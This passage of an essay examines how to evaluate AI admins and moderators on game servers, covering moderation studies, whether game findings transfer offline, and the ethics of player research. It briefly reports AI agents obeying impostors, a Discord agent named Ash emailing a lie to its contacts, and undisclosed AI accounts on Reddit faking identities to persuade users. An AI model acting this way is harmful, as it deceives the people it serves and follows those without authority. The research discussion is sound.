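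Harsher punishments didn't reduce reports more than milder ones. For voice chat, though, players played 21% fewer days after the harsher punishment, compared with 7% fewer after the milder one. An owner who wants offenders to stay and behave better would be wise to start with the milder punishment.

Li and colleagues couldn't control whom moderators punished first. They adjusted for nine measures of how people played, such as accuracy and deaths, but not for how serious the offence was. If moderators dealt with the worst cases first, the two groups differed from the start. The comparison also concerns decisions by people, so it can't show whether players respond the same way to decisions by AI. Its lesson about speed is the most useful one for AI moderators, since software can usually act much faster than a person. Activision says it has since shortened the time before punishment because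 of this group's research.

### The companies' own figures

Activision and Modulate have published larger effects for ToxMod, but the figures measure different things over different periods.

| Result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic voice chat down 25% to 33% | Not specified, during the two-month trial in 2023 | Olaizola Rosenblat |
| Player retention up 28% | Parts of the game without voice moderation, during the trial | Olaizola Rosenblat |
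| Players exposed to severe abuse down about 50% | Late August to October 2023, or since the November launch | Olaizola Rosenblat |
| Exposure to disruptive voice chat down 43% | January 2024 | Activision, October 2024 |
| Repeat voice offenders down 67% | Before a change in enforcement in June 2024 | Activision, October 2024 |
| 80% of punished players did not offend again | Nothing | Activision, October 2024 |
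| Repeat offences down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone | December 2024 | Activision, November 2025 |
| Mentions of disruptive play on social media down 46% in early 2025 | The previous five months | Activision, November 2025 |

The two 43% figures are unrelated, as one concerns what players hear and the other concerns repeat offences. The 50% figure has two dates because Olaizola Rosenblat's case study gives one period in its summary and another in its main text. Modulate sells ToxMod, and Activision wants players to believe that its games are pleasant, so both have an interest in favourable numbers.

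Only the retention figure clearly compares moderated and unmoderated play from the same period. But the case study doesn't explain how Activision decided which parts of the game to moderate. If the moderated parts were already more popular, players might have stayed longer even without moderation.

The other figures mostly compare a later period with an earlier one. The five months before early 2025 included the launch of Black Ops 6, when people presumably posted more about everything in the game, including bad behaviour. The 80% figure has no comparison, and many of those players might not have offended again even without punishment. A muted player also can't commit another voice offence, and one who starts a new account doesn't count as a repeat offender unless Activision connects the two. The figures are compatible with a large benefit from ToxMod, but they can't show how large it is.

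### Comparing Minecraft servers

Community servers offer many more comparisons, though owners rather than researchers decide how to run them. Frey and Sumner measured success by the size of a server's core group, the players who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Fewer than 5% of administrators built a core group of more than four people.

Among larger servers, those with more governance plugins tended to have larger core groups. This link remained when the researchers tested all their governance measures together, but a similar link between core group size and the range of problems the plugins covered did not. Larger servers also relied more on plugins that give administrators more power, but these plugins didn't predict a larger core group.

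Frey and Sumner interpret the main result causally, arguing that a server can't keep a large core group unless it solves problems such as vandalism and overloaded hardware, so good governance must come first. They acknowledge that a large core group could instead lead to good governance, or that a charismatic owner could be the reason for both the plugins and the players. Frey and colleagues similarly found that older, larger and more active communities had more written rules, but they too allow that the rules could be a cause or a result of success.

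An AI admin would pose the same difficulty, because popular servers can more easily afford a model's fees and have more work for it to do. Servers with AI admins might therefore do well even if the admins achieved nothing. A study could also miss harm by excluding servers that failed early. Frey and Sumner started with about 370,000 servers and excluded about 70,000 that lasted less than a month. If an AI admin drove everyone away within two weeks, a study with the same rule would leave that server out.

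To study moderation more closely, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) and three partner organisations analysed chat and reports from three private Minecraft servers between January and March 2022. About a quarter of the moderators' actions responded to hate or harassment, according to HSToday. Sinclair reports in *ADL studies hate, harassment on Minecraft servers* that a fifth of the players who were moderated were moderated more than once. Temporary bans seemed to correct behaviour better than mutes. The friendliest server had one moderator for every 41 players, compared with about one for every 500 on the others.

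The servers had around 21,000 players, but the study has only three cases for questions about how to run a server. With the same intraclass correlation of 0.05, and players spread evenly, 21,000 people on three servers provide about as much information as 60 unrelated people. The friendliest server may have benefited from its many moderators, its written guidelines, its size or the kind of players it attracted. Bans and mutes are also hard to compare, because a player who is banned for two weeks of a three-month study has less time to offend again than one who was muted and kept playing. Moderators may also have used bans and mutes for different offences.

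### A trial worth copying

The best example to follow for a trial on game servers is a study on Reddit, whose communities, like Minecraft servers, have their own rules and volunteer moderators. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a private conversation with a chatbot would make people less abusive. They approached the moderators of 58 communities, and seven took part. They published their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

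When moderators removed a comment that a separate program also rated as toxic, the researchers invited its writer to talk to a chatbot. They then randomly assigned those who agreed. Some talked to a chatbot that told stories, cited the community's rules or encouraged reflection, and others got no conversation. Only about 12% of those invited agreed, so comparing people who talked to the chatbot with people who ignored the invitation would mostly have measured existing differences between the two groups.

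In all, 893 people took part. Many conversations went well, and some people expressed regret or asked for advice. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, people assigned to a chatbot didn't differ significantly from the control group in how much they posted, how toxic their comments were or how often moderators removed them. People who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the pleasant conversations may have been with people who rarely caused trouble.

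A server owner who read only the transcripts would probably have called the chatbot a success. Researchers testing an AI admin should likewise measure what players do in the following weeks, regardless of what they say to the admin.

The trial's comparison between two versions of its chatbot is much weaker than its other comparisons, because people weren't randomly assigned to a version. Foote and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's instructions and the invitation partway through because people found the first version condescending. The share of reflective conversations rose from 12% to 34%, and the share of hostile ones fell from 29% to 11%. But the softer invitation attracted only 9% of those who received it, compared with 20% before, so the improvement could come from better instructions or from a more agreeable set of volunteers.

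Game researchers would need to change the design to assign whole servers instead of individual players. Assigning individuals works on Reddit because each participant is one among thousands or millions and is unlikely to affect the control group. On a server with forty regulars, everyone would soon hear what the chatbot had told one player. Researchers would also need a way to handle players who had not agreed to take part.

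### Players who move and models that change

Even whole servers can affect one another. Zhong and Frey (2020), in *Institutional Similarity Drives Cultural Similarity among Online Communities*, followed several thousand Minecraft servers for five months and linked those that shared players or had similar plugins. Having similar plugins influenced which servers shared players much more than sharing players influenced which servers had similar plugins. An AI moderator might therefore make a server calmer by changing who plays there, without changing how anyone behaves.

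The people who leave could also distort the comparison. In the staggered rollout, reports on the waiting servers fell from 11 to 10. Suppose they would have fallen to 9 if griefers banned by the AI moderator hadn't moved there. The true effect would then be −4 − (−2) = −2 instead of −3, and part of the apparent benefit would come from griefers moving to the waiting servers. Player IDs stay the same across Minecraft servers, so researchers can follow banned accounts. They could also group servers that share members, and give the moderator to all or none of the servers in each group.

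The moderator can change during a study as well. In the Reddit trial, early participants talked to GPT-3.5 and later ones to GPT-4. Foote and colleagues knew about the switch and adjusted for it, but a provider could update a model without telling its customers. If the new version were stricter, the trial would average the effects of two moderators. Researchers could detect such an update by sending the model the same 200 test messages every day and checking whether its verdicts change.

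The measure of success needs the same care, especially if it comes from the AI moderator. The moderator may flag less abuse because players behave better, or because they have learned insults that it doesn't recognise. Players' reports can also mislead. In the rollout example, they might have fallen from 12 to 8 partly because players assumed that the AI would notice abuse without their help.

One improvement is to run the same model on every server but let it act on only half of them, except in emergencies. Both groups would then have counts from the same detector before and during the trial. But players would have a reason to invent new insults only on the servers where the model punished the old ones, so flags there could still decline more than abuse did. Hand-labelling a random sample of messages from all the servers would show whether abuse itself declined, as long as the labellers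 didn't know where the model was acting.

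## How far results from games apply outside them

A good trial on fifty servers could establish how an AI admin affects the people who play there, but it would not by itself show whether the result applies to an agent in an office, a school or a benefits agency. Social scientists have argued for more than twenty years about the similar question of whether people's behaviour in online games is evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

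### Forty copies of one world

In *On the Research Value of Large Games* (2005), the economist Edward Castronova pointed out that nobody can rerun a real society's history with one thing changed. But game companies run many copies of the same world, and their designers can vary "almost everything except human nature itself". He compared large games to supercolliders, which are expensive but let physicists observe directly what they would otherwise have to infer.

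Castronova's main example was the fantasy game EverQuest, which had 40 servers in August 2001. Sellers advertised in a chat channel that reached only players in the same area, so everyone gained by trading in one place, but no rule determined which place. He asked players where they would go to sell an item. On most servers, more than 80% named a single area. The market was in East Commons on 27 servers, Greater Faydark on nine and North Freeport on four. Greater Faydark was far from most travel routes, yet markets that started there stayed, because buyers and sellers each went where they expected to find the other.

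Researchers could run forty copies of a Minecraft server with the same AI admin to test whether chance differences in its early rulings lead players to adopt different norms. For example, players on some copies might come to treat forests as common land, while players on others let the first builder take them.

Castronova also argued that any good theory of human interaction should work in every large society, so supply and demand must operate in EverQuest as they do in San Diego. This argument assumes much of what a sceptic would want proved. Castronova, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, therefore tested whether people in a fantasy game buy less of something when its price rises.

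They built Arden, a game world based on Shakespeare's *Richard III*, and made an exact copy. The 43 participants were students who played for course credit. The last digit of their Social Security number determined which version they entered, and they didn't know that there were two. A basic health potion cost 15 gold pieces in one version and 30 in the other. Over about a month, the 22 students in the cheaper world bought 597 potions, or 27.14 each, and the 21 in the dearer world bought 324, or 15.43 each. Doubling the price therefore cut purchases by 43.1%, which gives a price elasticity of

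−43.1% / 100% = −0.431

The researchers considered this an ordinary figure for real goods. But their software counted only the potions sold, not who bought them, so they had to guess how much purchases varied between students. In one calculation, they assumed the standard deviation was half the average, which makes the difference between the worlds 3.5 times its standard error, well above the usual threshold of about two. If a few students hoarded potions and the standard deviation was as large as the average, the difference would be only about 1.75 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

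The law of demand is also an easy test to pass. Students had only a few hundred gold pieces early in the game, when the potion was most useful, so many would have bought fewer at the higher price without thinking about it. Castronova and colleagues note that economists have found normal economic behaviour even in pigeons. People who respond to prices in a game as they do outside it may still think differently about fairness or honesty while playing.

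### Williams's condition

In *Online Behavior is Real*, Castronova summarised two 2009 papers as showing that economic behaviour in virtual environments matches behaviour in the real world. But the communication researcher Dmitri Williams, who co-wrote one of them, set a stricter condition for research in general, which he called the mapping principle. Researchers must show that people do a particular thing in a game as they do it elsewhere before drawing conclusions from it. The blog post *An endless map* quotes a warning that "we cannot automatically treat virtual worlds as equivalent to one another", because software determines what people can do and whom they can talk to. A finding about quarrels over land on one Minecraft server might not even apply to another that has a plugin for private plots.

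Some behaviour in virtual worlds matches behaviour offline. The British Psychological Society describes a study of 835 two-person encounters in Second Life, an online world where people meet through digital characters. The closer two characters stood, the less likely they were to face each other, as with people in physical space. But this behaviour is close to a reflex. In Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* (2014), Jeremy Bailenson, who studies virtual reality at Stanford, said that people flinch from a ball whether it is real or virtual, but think before they answer a marriage proposal. Deciding whether an AI admin has treated you fairly is more like answering the proposal, because it also takes thought.

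### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

The longest dispute over this kind of evidence concerns an accidental epidemic in the fantasy game World of Warcraft. On 13 September 2005, the game's publisher, Blizzard, added a dungeon whose monster infected players with Corrupted Blood, a spell that drained their health and spread to anyone nearby. Blizzard meant the infection to stay in the dungeon, but players carried it to crowded cities by teleporting while infected, or by putting infected pets away and bringing them out again there. Weak characters died quickly, while computer-controlled shopkeepers survived and kept infecting customers. Blizzard tried a quarantine and, when that failed, reset the servers.

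Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) argued in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* that disease outbreaks in games could improve models of real epidemics. Ordinary simulations rely on data about how people move in normal times, but a game has real people who make unexpected choices. In the Corrupted Blood outbreak, for example, players with healing powers rushed to help, and may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infected players alive long enough to infect others. Fefferman told Kill Screen that players keep their moral core, especially in games where they have spent years on a character.

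Critics doubted that the outbreak in the game was similar enough to a real one. LabLit, an online magazine, objected that the disease left no immunity and that players came into contact in different ways than people do outside the game. Castronova himself told Nautilus that losing a character was more like losing a pet than dying. Nick Yee, a researcher whose character died repeatedly, found it "simply hilarious" that everyone was dying and nobody knew why.

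The evidence was also poor. Blizzard had not recorded where players went, so Lofgren and Fefferman relied on forum posts and videos. Even the length of the outbreak is uncertain. It lasted a few days according to Nautilus, and a month according to Naweed, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) in *Even Recovering your Corpse was Lethal*. Naweed and colleagues collected written memories from 59 players and concluded that the event had become "virtually real" to them. Their conclusion counts against the view that nobody took the outbreak seriously, but players who cared about it were probably more likely to answer a survey years later.

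McVernon and Vally (2022), in *Did an accidental 'blood plague' in World of Warcraft help scientists*, wrote that disease modellers had made no meaningful use of such data, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the outbreak changed how Lofgren and Fefferman thought. Both had exposed their own characters out of curiosity, and they realised that their models included nobody who would do that. Lofgren's later work on hospital infections allowed for doctors and nurses who forget to wash their hands. Some critics said that griefers who spread the disease on purpose had no real-world counterpart. In comments reproduced on Wowhead, Lofgren replied that people who knowingly ignored the risk of infecting others during COVID-19 came close.

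Corrupted Blood was therefore useful for discovering what people might do, but not for estimating how many would do it, and the same is likely true of research on AI admins.

### What carries over to other AI agents

Researchers who study an AI agent have an advantage over Castronova and Lofgren: they can run the same software on a game server and in an office. The agent's instructions and messages will still differ between the two settings, and a model might take requests less seriously if they seem to be part of a game. But faults in how the model interprets a conversation are more likely to carry over than anything that depends on players' motives.

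| Finding on a server | Does it plausibly carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses one speaker with another | Yes, as a fault to test for | Models also lost track of people in Muses-Bench's simulated offices |
| The agent obeys someone without authority | Yes, as a fault to test for | An agent on Discord obeyed an impostor with no game involved |
| The agent overlooks an absent person's objection | Probably, if it receives a similar amount of chat history | The cause is missing or neglected text |
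| How often people attack the agent | No | It depends on what they gain and what happens if someone catches them |
| What division people accept as fair | Doubtful | It depends on what they stand to lose and what they are used to |

### Which way servers would mislead

The most obvious difference is that players have less to lose. Wren might lose a forest, whereas someone whose benefits claim an agent mishandles might lose their home. Players can more easily accept a bad decision, so a server study would probably overstate how willing employees, pupils or claimants would be to accept the same treatment. Players may also try to fool an agent just to see what happens, which would make casual attacks look more common than they are in an office. But few people would spend months planning how to trick an AI admin into giving them a diamond sword, while some might do so to defraud a payroll system.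 A server study could therefore understate the danger from skilled fraud in workplaces and public services.

Many games also allow players to attack and deceive one another, and some reward them for it. An employee who impersonates the boss can lose their job, so attack rates measured on a game server would probably be higher than those in a workplace. They might be closer to the rates in a school, where pupils also test the rules for fun. But players who are used to insults may tolerate a rude agent, so a study on a game server would understate how much the agent's rudeness could upset a pupil or a claimant.

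Players are not a representative sample of the public. According to The Walrus, the 3,500 EverQuest players whom Castronova surveyed had an average age of 24, were overwhelmingly male and played for more than 20 hours a week. Chesney et al. (2009) warn in *Virtual world experimentation* that people who use virtual worlds may behave differently from the groups researchers usually study. Young players who have typed commands for years probably know how to get what they want from an agent, so a server study would overstate how well the agent serves people who rarely use computers. This matters most in public services. Such players may also be better than the average office worker at finding the agent's weaknesses, which would make it look easier to fool than it would be in an office. The players' ages might match those of pupils in a school, but the study would miss pupils who don't play games.

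Players can also leave a game easily. In Dark Age of Camelot, another game that Castronova studied, players could leave a group at any time, and the worst consequence was their companions' annoyance. Surveys of the players who stay can therefore understate how many people dislike an agent. If 40 of 100 people dislike it and 30 of them leave the server, only 10 of the remaining 70, or 14%, will report disliking it. In an office where nobody quits over the agent, the figure would be 40%. The game survey would be at least as misleading for a school or a benefits agency, because pupils have to attend and claimants usually have nowhere else to go.

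Finally, a server's owner has powers that no manager, head teacher or official has. Blizzard could end an in-game plague by resetting its servers. When EverQuest's designers opened a more convenient trading area, players on every server abandoned the old markets. But a school can't reset its pupils' memories after a false accusation. Studies on game servers will therefore tend to understate the lasting harm from an agent's mistakes.

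Having one person in charge also makes the agent's task easier. In a workplace, a line manager, the personnel department and the law may all limit what an employee can ask for. An agent that resolved every conflict on a server by obeying the owner might look reliable in a study there, but carry out a manager's unlawful order in an office. This fault is especially serious in public services, where the law limits even the most senior official.

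### The same conflict in two places

Researchers could measure some of these differences by giving the same agent the same conflict on a server and in a workplace chat. On the server, Tomas asks the agent to clear the forest while Wren, who objected a week earlier, is offline. In the workplace, an employee asks the agent to delete old design files to make room for a catalogue, though an absent colleague asked a week earlier that people keep them. The model version, permissions and amount of chat history should be identical, and both settings need backups. Before the test, the researchers would define failure as removing the trees or files without first mentioning the absent person's objection. They could add a second conflict in which someone copies the display name of the owner or manager and orders the agent to remove a member.

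The first stage would use scripted messages that differ only in the details of the setting, so any difference in failure rates would come from the agent and not from how people behave. With 200 differently worded scripts in each setting, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 10% to 20%. If the agent failed in 10% of cases in both settings, the true rates could still differ by about six percentage points in either direction, so the researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

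If the rates differed, the researchers could change one thing at a time, for example by using the office wording on the game server. This follows Ducheneaut's (2010) argument in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories* that where games and the real world don't match, researchers can learn why and account for the difference.

In the second stage, volunteers in both places would use the agent for several weeks, and the researchers would count attempts to manipulate it separately from successes. For example, in every 10,000 requests, players might make 80 attempts and succeed in 10% of them, while employees might make five and succeed in 12%. The agent would then take eight harmful actions on the server and, on average, 0.6 in the office. Using the server's total as an estimate for the office would give a figure about 13 times too high, even though the agent was about equally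 easy to fool in both places.

Even if server results closely matched results from an office, they might still not apply to a school, which would need its own comparison. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) sets a similar standard for AI systems trained in simulations. It calls for developers to validate the simulated environment for its intended use and to test the system in the real world before deploying it.

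## Consent, children and privacy in research on real players

Researchers who want to test an AI admin on a community server need the players' consent as well as the owner's. The owner controls the machine and can easily install the agent, but the players may lose a forest or get banned by mistake, and the researchers will be reading their chat. The owner also has an incentive to agree, because the researchers may supply a free admin.

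### Who has to agree

The group of players keeps changing. If forty regulars approve an eight-week trial and five newcomers join each week, half of the eighty participants by the end will not have voted. Staff are participants too, since the agent may overrule them and they will have to handle the complaints.

Adding a line about research to a server's terms is not enough to get informed consent from its players. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, point out that legal scholars and ethics boards don't regard using a platform as meaningful agreement to take part in research. To give informed consent, people have to know what the researchers will do and what could go wrong, and be able to refuse or withdraw without penalty. Players who refuse a server's terms lose access to the server, their friends there and everything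 they have built.

Opting out of a shared world is also harder than opting out of a survey. Wren can refuse to talk to the agent or to let researchers use her data, but if Tomas can still ask it to clear the forest, she remains part of the experiment. To leave her out, the server's software would have to stop the agent from touching anything she had built or planted, and send any dispute involving her to a human. It would also have to remove her messages from the chat that the model reads. The model might then misjudge Tomas, because it would see only his side of an argument with her.

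### When an ethics board can waive consent

Ethics boards, which review studies before they begin, sometimes waive the requirement to get participants' consent. Sen and colleagues list four conditions that the US rules set for a waiver. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should get relevant information afterwards where appropriate. Under a fifth condition in the current rules, researchers may use identifiable data only if the study would be impracticable without it.

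Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described a similar test in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She considers a study low-risk only if people face the same sort of risk in daily life. She would also ask whether what researchers are likely to learn justifies going without consent, and would require them to tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

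A trial of an AI admin would probably fail the practicability condition, because researchers can ask every player for consent at login. They don't need secrecy either. Players have to know about an AI admin before they can ask it for anything, so testing a disclosed agent is also more realistic. The researchers might want to hide some details, such as which of two versions a server runs, but they can tell players in advance that some details will be withheld.

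"Minimal risk" is judged by comparison with daily life, and it can be interpreted broadly. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* describes an experiment with corrections on Twitter for which a board at MIT waived consent. The researchers reasoned that Twitter users are often already misinformed about who runs an account, and they did not debrief the people involved. The same reasoning would allow a researcher to burn down players' houses in Minecraft because vandalism is common on its servers. The comparison with daily life makes more sense for risks that people knowingly accept than for harms that the community is trying to stop.

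### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts in *How Far Did They Go?* Language models wrote the comments. To personalise them, other models guessed people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. About 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

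The forum banned AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking this rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment by hand for harm. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April.

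The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university at first declined, arguing that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal, though it formally warned the principal investigator. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers eventually apologised in full.

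In April 2024, before the Reddit study began, an ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university says it was not responsible because the lead researcher left in September and began the study afterwards. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that nobody sought approval for the switch to personalised ones. Researchers testing an AI admin could make the same mistake if they gave it the power to ban people halfway through a study without new approval. Such a change should require both approval from the ethics board and consent from the players.

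The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. An offline test can't show whether people change their minds in a live debate, but the study could have used one to answer some of its questions without deceiving anyone.

Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argued that the study had harmed the forum because members may no longer trust that they are debating people. Hurst compared the moderators to school administrators, whom researchers would ask before approaching pupils. The ethics committee at the researchers' university now intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments. Secret AI players on a small server could do similar damage, since regulars might start to suspect every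 newcomer of being an AI.

### What Cicero's opponents knew

Meta's AI system Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. According to Meta, Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people between August and October 2022 and sent an average of 130 messages per game.

The website webDiplomacy.net told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI agents. But Cicero's opponents did not know that they were facing one in their game, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022). The team wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as human, and feared that people would treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the AI so that they could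 attack it. After the games, the team told every opponent about Cicero, asked for permission to publish their conversations and offered them a way to contact the researchers.

This study was conducted much better than the Reddit experiment. The site cooperated, users had at least a general warning, and opponents could keep their conversations from being published. But opponents could not refuse the encounter with the agent. That is easier to defend in Diplomacy, where players expect to be deceived and lose only a game, than on a server where players rely on the admin to be honest.

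A company that repeated the test in the European Union would also have to consider the AI Act. The Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment of July 2026 mainly postponed other duties, which cover systems the Act classes as high-risk. Researchers should check the amended wording, but they should tell players that an admin is an AI even if the law doesn't require it, because they lose little by doing so.

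### Experiments that communities help design

The Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) describes software that J. Nathan Matias originally developed for his doctorate to let online moderators test their own policies. Moderators give a CivilServant account as much access as they choose. The software watches for events such as new posts, randomly assigns them to groups and carries out the experiment. For example, it might put the community's rules at the top of some discussions but not others, and compare how many comments moderators have to remove. The researchers report the results back to the community.

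Communities help design CivilServant's experiments, and university ethics boards approve the procedures, according to the project's website. A 2018 paper from the project, also called *CivilServant*, describes two experiments on Reddit that ended in public debriefings, where members could discuss the results. Moderators used the evidence to change how they worked, and other communities repeated the experiments. The same arrangement would suit a Minecraft server, where an owner could grant the researchers' agent a few commands and withdraw them at any time.

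Moderators can't speak for every member, however. In a later study with a feminist community on Reddit, the moderators helped plan the experiment and approved it on members' behalf. The researchers sent a private message to some first-time commenters. They debriefed participants afterwards instead of asking for consent beforehand, because the risks were small and nobody could know who would comment. In 2020 they contacted 1,177 participants, of whom ten logged in to see their data and three withdrew. The rest may have been content, or may never have read the debriefing message. Several people the moderators had banned wrote back to complain about the moderators.

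A vote on a game server has the same weakness, because people the owner has already removed have no say in the trial, even though the agent may judge them if they return.

### Children and vulnerable players

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists the law as applying to Minecraft servers that collect such data. COPPA covers commercial services, so a free hobby server may fall outside it. A university would still be unwise to give children less protection just because its server makes no money.

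Regulators began to enforce a stricter version of the COPPA rule on 22 April 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule*, a service must now get separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. The law firm Finnegan adds that the service must get written assurances that those third parties will keep the data secure. In an AI admin trial, a child's chat might go to both a model provider and a university. A parent could reasonably agree to share it with the provider, because the agent can't work otherwise, but refuse to share it with the university.

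Server owners often don't know which players are children. The privacy page in Rice Network's *Legal Documents* sets no minimum age for its servers and tells users to follow the age limits of Discord and Microsoft. According to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*, the US Federal Trade Commission said in February 2026 that it would not penalise companies for collecting data without a parent's prior consent to check a child's age, as long as they followed the rest of the COPPA rule. For a small server, storing identity documents would create a new risk. Asking for a year of birth is safer, but children can give a false one.

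Researchers could avoid involving children at first by starting with servers that admit only adults. But they would then learn nothing about how the agent treats children, who are a large part of Minecraft's audience and probably less able to challenge a bad decision. A sensible next step would be a server for children where the agent could talk to players and alert staff but could not punish anyone. Both the child and a parent should agree to the child taking part.

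Minecraft's Usage Guidelines make server operators responsible for following child protection laws, according to ConductAtlas' *Age Restrictions and Minor User Provisions*. A rewrite in June 2026 removed a clause on content moderation, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which suggests that moderation standards may now come from the law or from separate community guidelines. A research plan should therefore state which behaviour the agent may punish instead of referring to Mojang's guidelines.

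Some servers exist for people whom a mistake would hurt more than most. On Autcraft, whose players are autistic, one player asked the server's AI for a virtual hug and got one, according to a conversation posted under AutismFather's announcement. The exchange was harmless because that AI had no power over anyone. If it could also ban people, a player banned by mistake might lose a trusted companion and one of the few places where they felt safe. Researchers should choose such a server only if they have a reason to study that group in particular, since the owner's willingness is not enough. They should also involve its players and their parents from the start.

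### Chat, voices and buildings as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly. A username or player ID can therefore count, even if nobody on the server knows the player's real name. Replacing usernames with codes helps, but the data remains personal for a researcher who can match the codes to the usernames. If a service relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give it for children under 16, though countries can lower that age to as low as 13. Health information gets extra protection, and a log that shows a username on Autcraft, a Minecraft server for autistic children and their families, may reveal a diagnosis even if it contains no chat.

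The US rule treats voiceprints, which identify people by how they sound, as children's personal information. According to National Law Review's *COPPA Rule Countdown to Kids Rule Changes* (2026), privacy policies also need new wording on audio files and on persistent identifiers, such as an account ID that stays the same between visits. A microphone can also record people who never joined the server, such as a player's younger sister. Text is enough for most questions about an AI admin, so researchers should collect voice only if the study is about voice, and delete the recording once they have a checked transcript.

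Removing names from chat doesn't make it anonymous. In *Reddit Research Ethics*, Reagle tested whether search services could find the sources of Reddit quotations in research reports. He found all three sources that the reports had quoted word for word, and 11 of the 19 they had reworded. Most server chat is harder to search for than Reddit, but other players who were there would recognise a player named Wren from a remark about oak trees by the river. A screenshot of a distinctive castle could identify its builder to anyone who had visited it. Map coordinates and the times when someone plays can also identify them.

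Software can remove many personal details before researchers see them. The Cicero team trained its dialogue model on messages from 40,408 earlier games, after webDiplomacy had run an automatic filter over them. When the team compared the results with 100 games that people had checked by hand, the filter had missed nothing. But if it had missed something in 3% of all games, or about 1,200 of them, a sample of 100 would have shown no misses about 5% of the time. The team also kept the messages private, a sensible second precaution. The ADL used anonymised logs in its study of three Minecraft servers. Researchers can publish counts and invented examples, and let others inspect the original chat only under supervision.

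A wrongful ban can harm a player through the released research data as well as in the game. If researchers release a table that lists player 17 as banned for threats, and the ban was a mistake, other players who recognise player 17 may believe that person made threats. Corrections therefore have to reach every copy of the data.

### Staged griefing

Researchers studying how an AI admin handles an attack may not want to wait for a real griefer. Sen and colleagues call research that deliberately introduces such risks a "social challenge study", by analogy with medical trials that infect healthy volunteers. In those trials, the volunteers know what they are agreeing to. Doctors use the lowest dose that works, exclude especially vulnerable people, and keep the infection from spreading to others.

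A researcher who secretly plays the griefer on a live server is a confederate, and Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) note in *Bots as Virtual Confederates* that using confederates always involves deception. If the researcher falsely accuses a player of threatening someone, that player's friends may avoid her, staff may waste an evening on the case, and the agent may repeat the accusation elsewhere. The Discord agent Ash, for example, emailed a lie to its whole contact list.

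Explaining the experiment afterwards might not clear Wren's name. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that people who had seen political misinformation often remained worse informed after a standard debriefing than if they had never seen it. They recommend debriefing people as soon as possible. The effect may differ for gossip about a friend, but researchers should never stage an accusation against a real player who hasn't agreed to be its target.

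It is safer to recruit adults who agree to attack and be attacked on a copy of the server. They can take turns as griefer, victim and bystander, start with a stolen pickaxe and move on to false threats, and stop whenever they like. Researchers should leave out anyone who has recently suffered harassment. The copy must have no connection to the real server's ban list, Discord channel or email. Players should be able to keep their buildings out of the copy, and researchers should not copy players' private chests or messages.

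*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* shows one way to recruit players for such servers. The researchers created six Reddit communities, recruited people through advertisements and randomly assigned them to the communities for a four-week discussion. Researchers could likewise assign players at random to copies of a server running in parallel, some with one version of the agent and some with another.

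The testers would know that the threats were staged, and they wouldn't lose a friend or a forest they had spent months on. Such a test could show that a particular lie fools the agent, but not how often real griefers would try it or how a real victim would feel.

Researchers could use decoys on the live server to answer the question about real griefers. Computer security researchers study attackers by setting up honeypots, which are systems that look vulnerable. On Wren's server, researchers could build an unguarded house under their own account and see whether anyone burned it down, what the culprit told the AI admin and whether the admin believed it. No other player would lose anything. The griefer would still be studied without having agreed to it, and Sen and colleagues ask what researchers owe to attackers in that position. A notice that the server contains decoys would partly meet this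 objection, but it might make griefers more careful.

### What it costs to do no research

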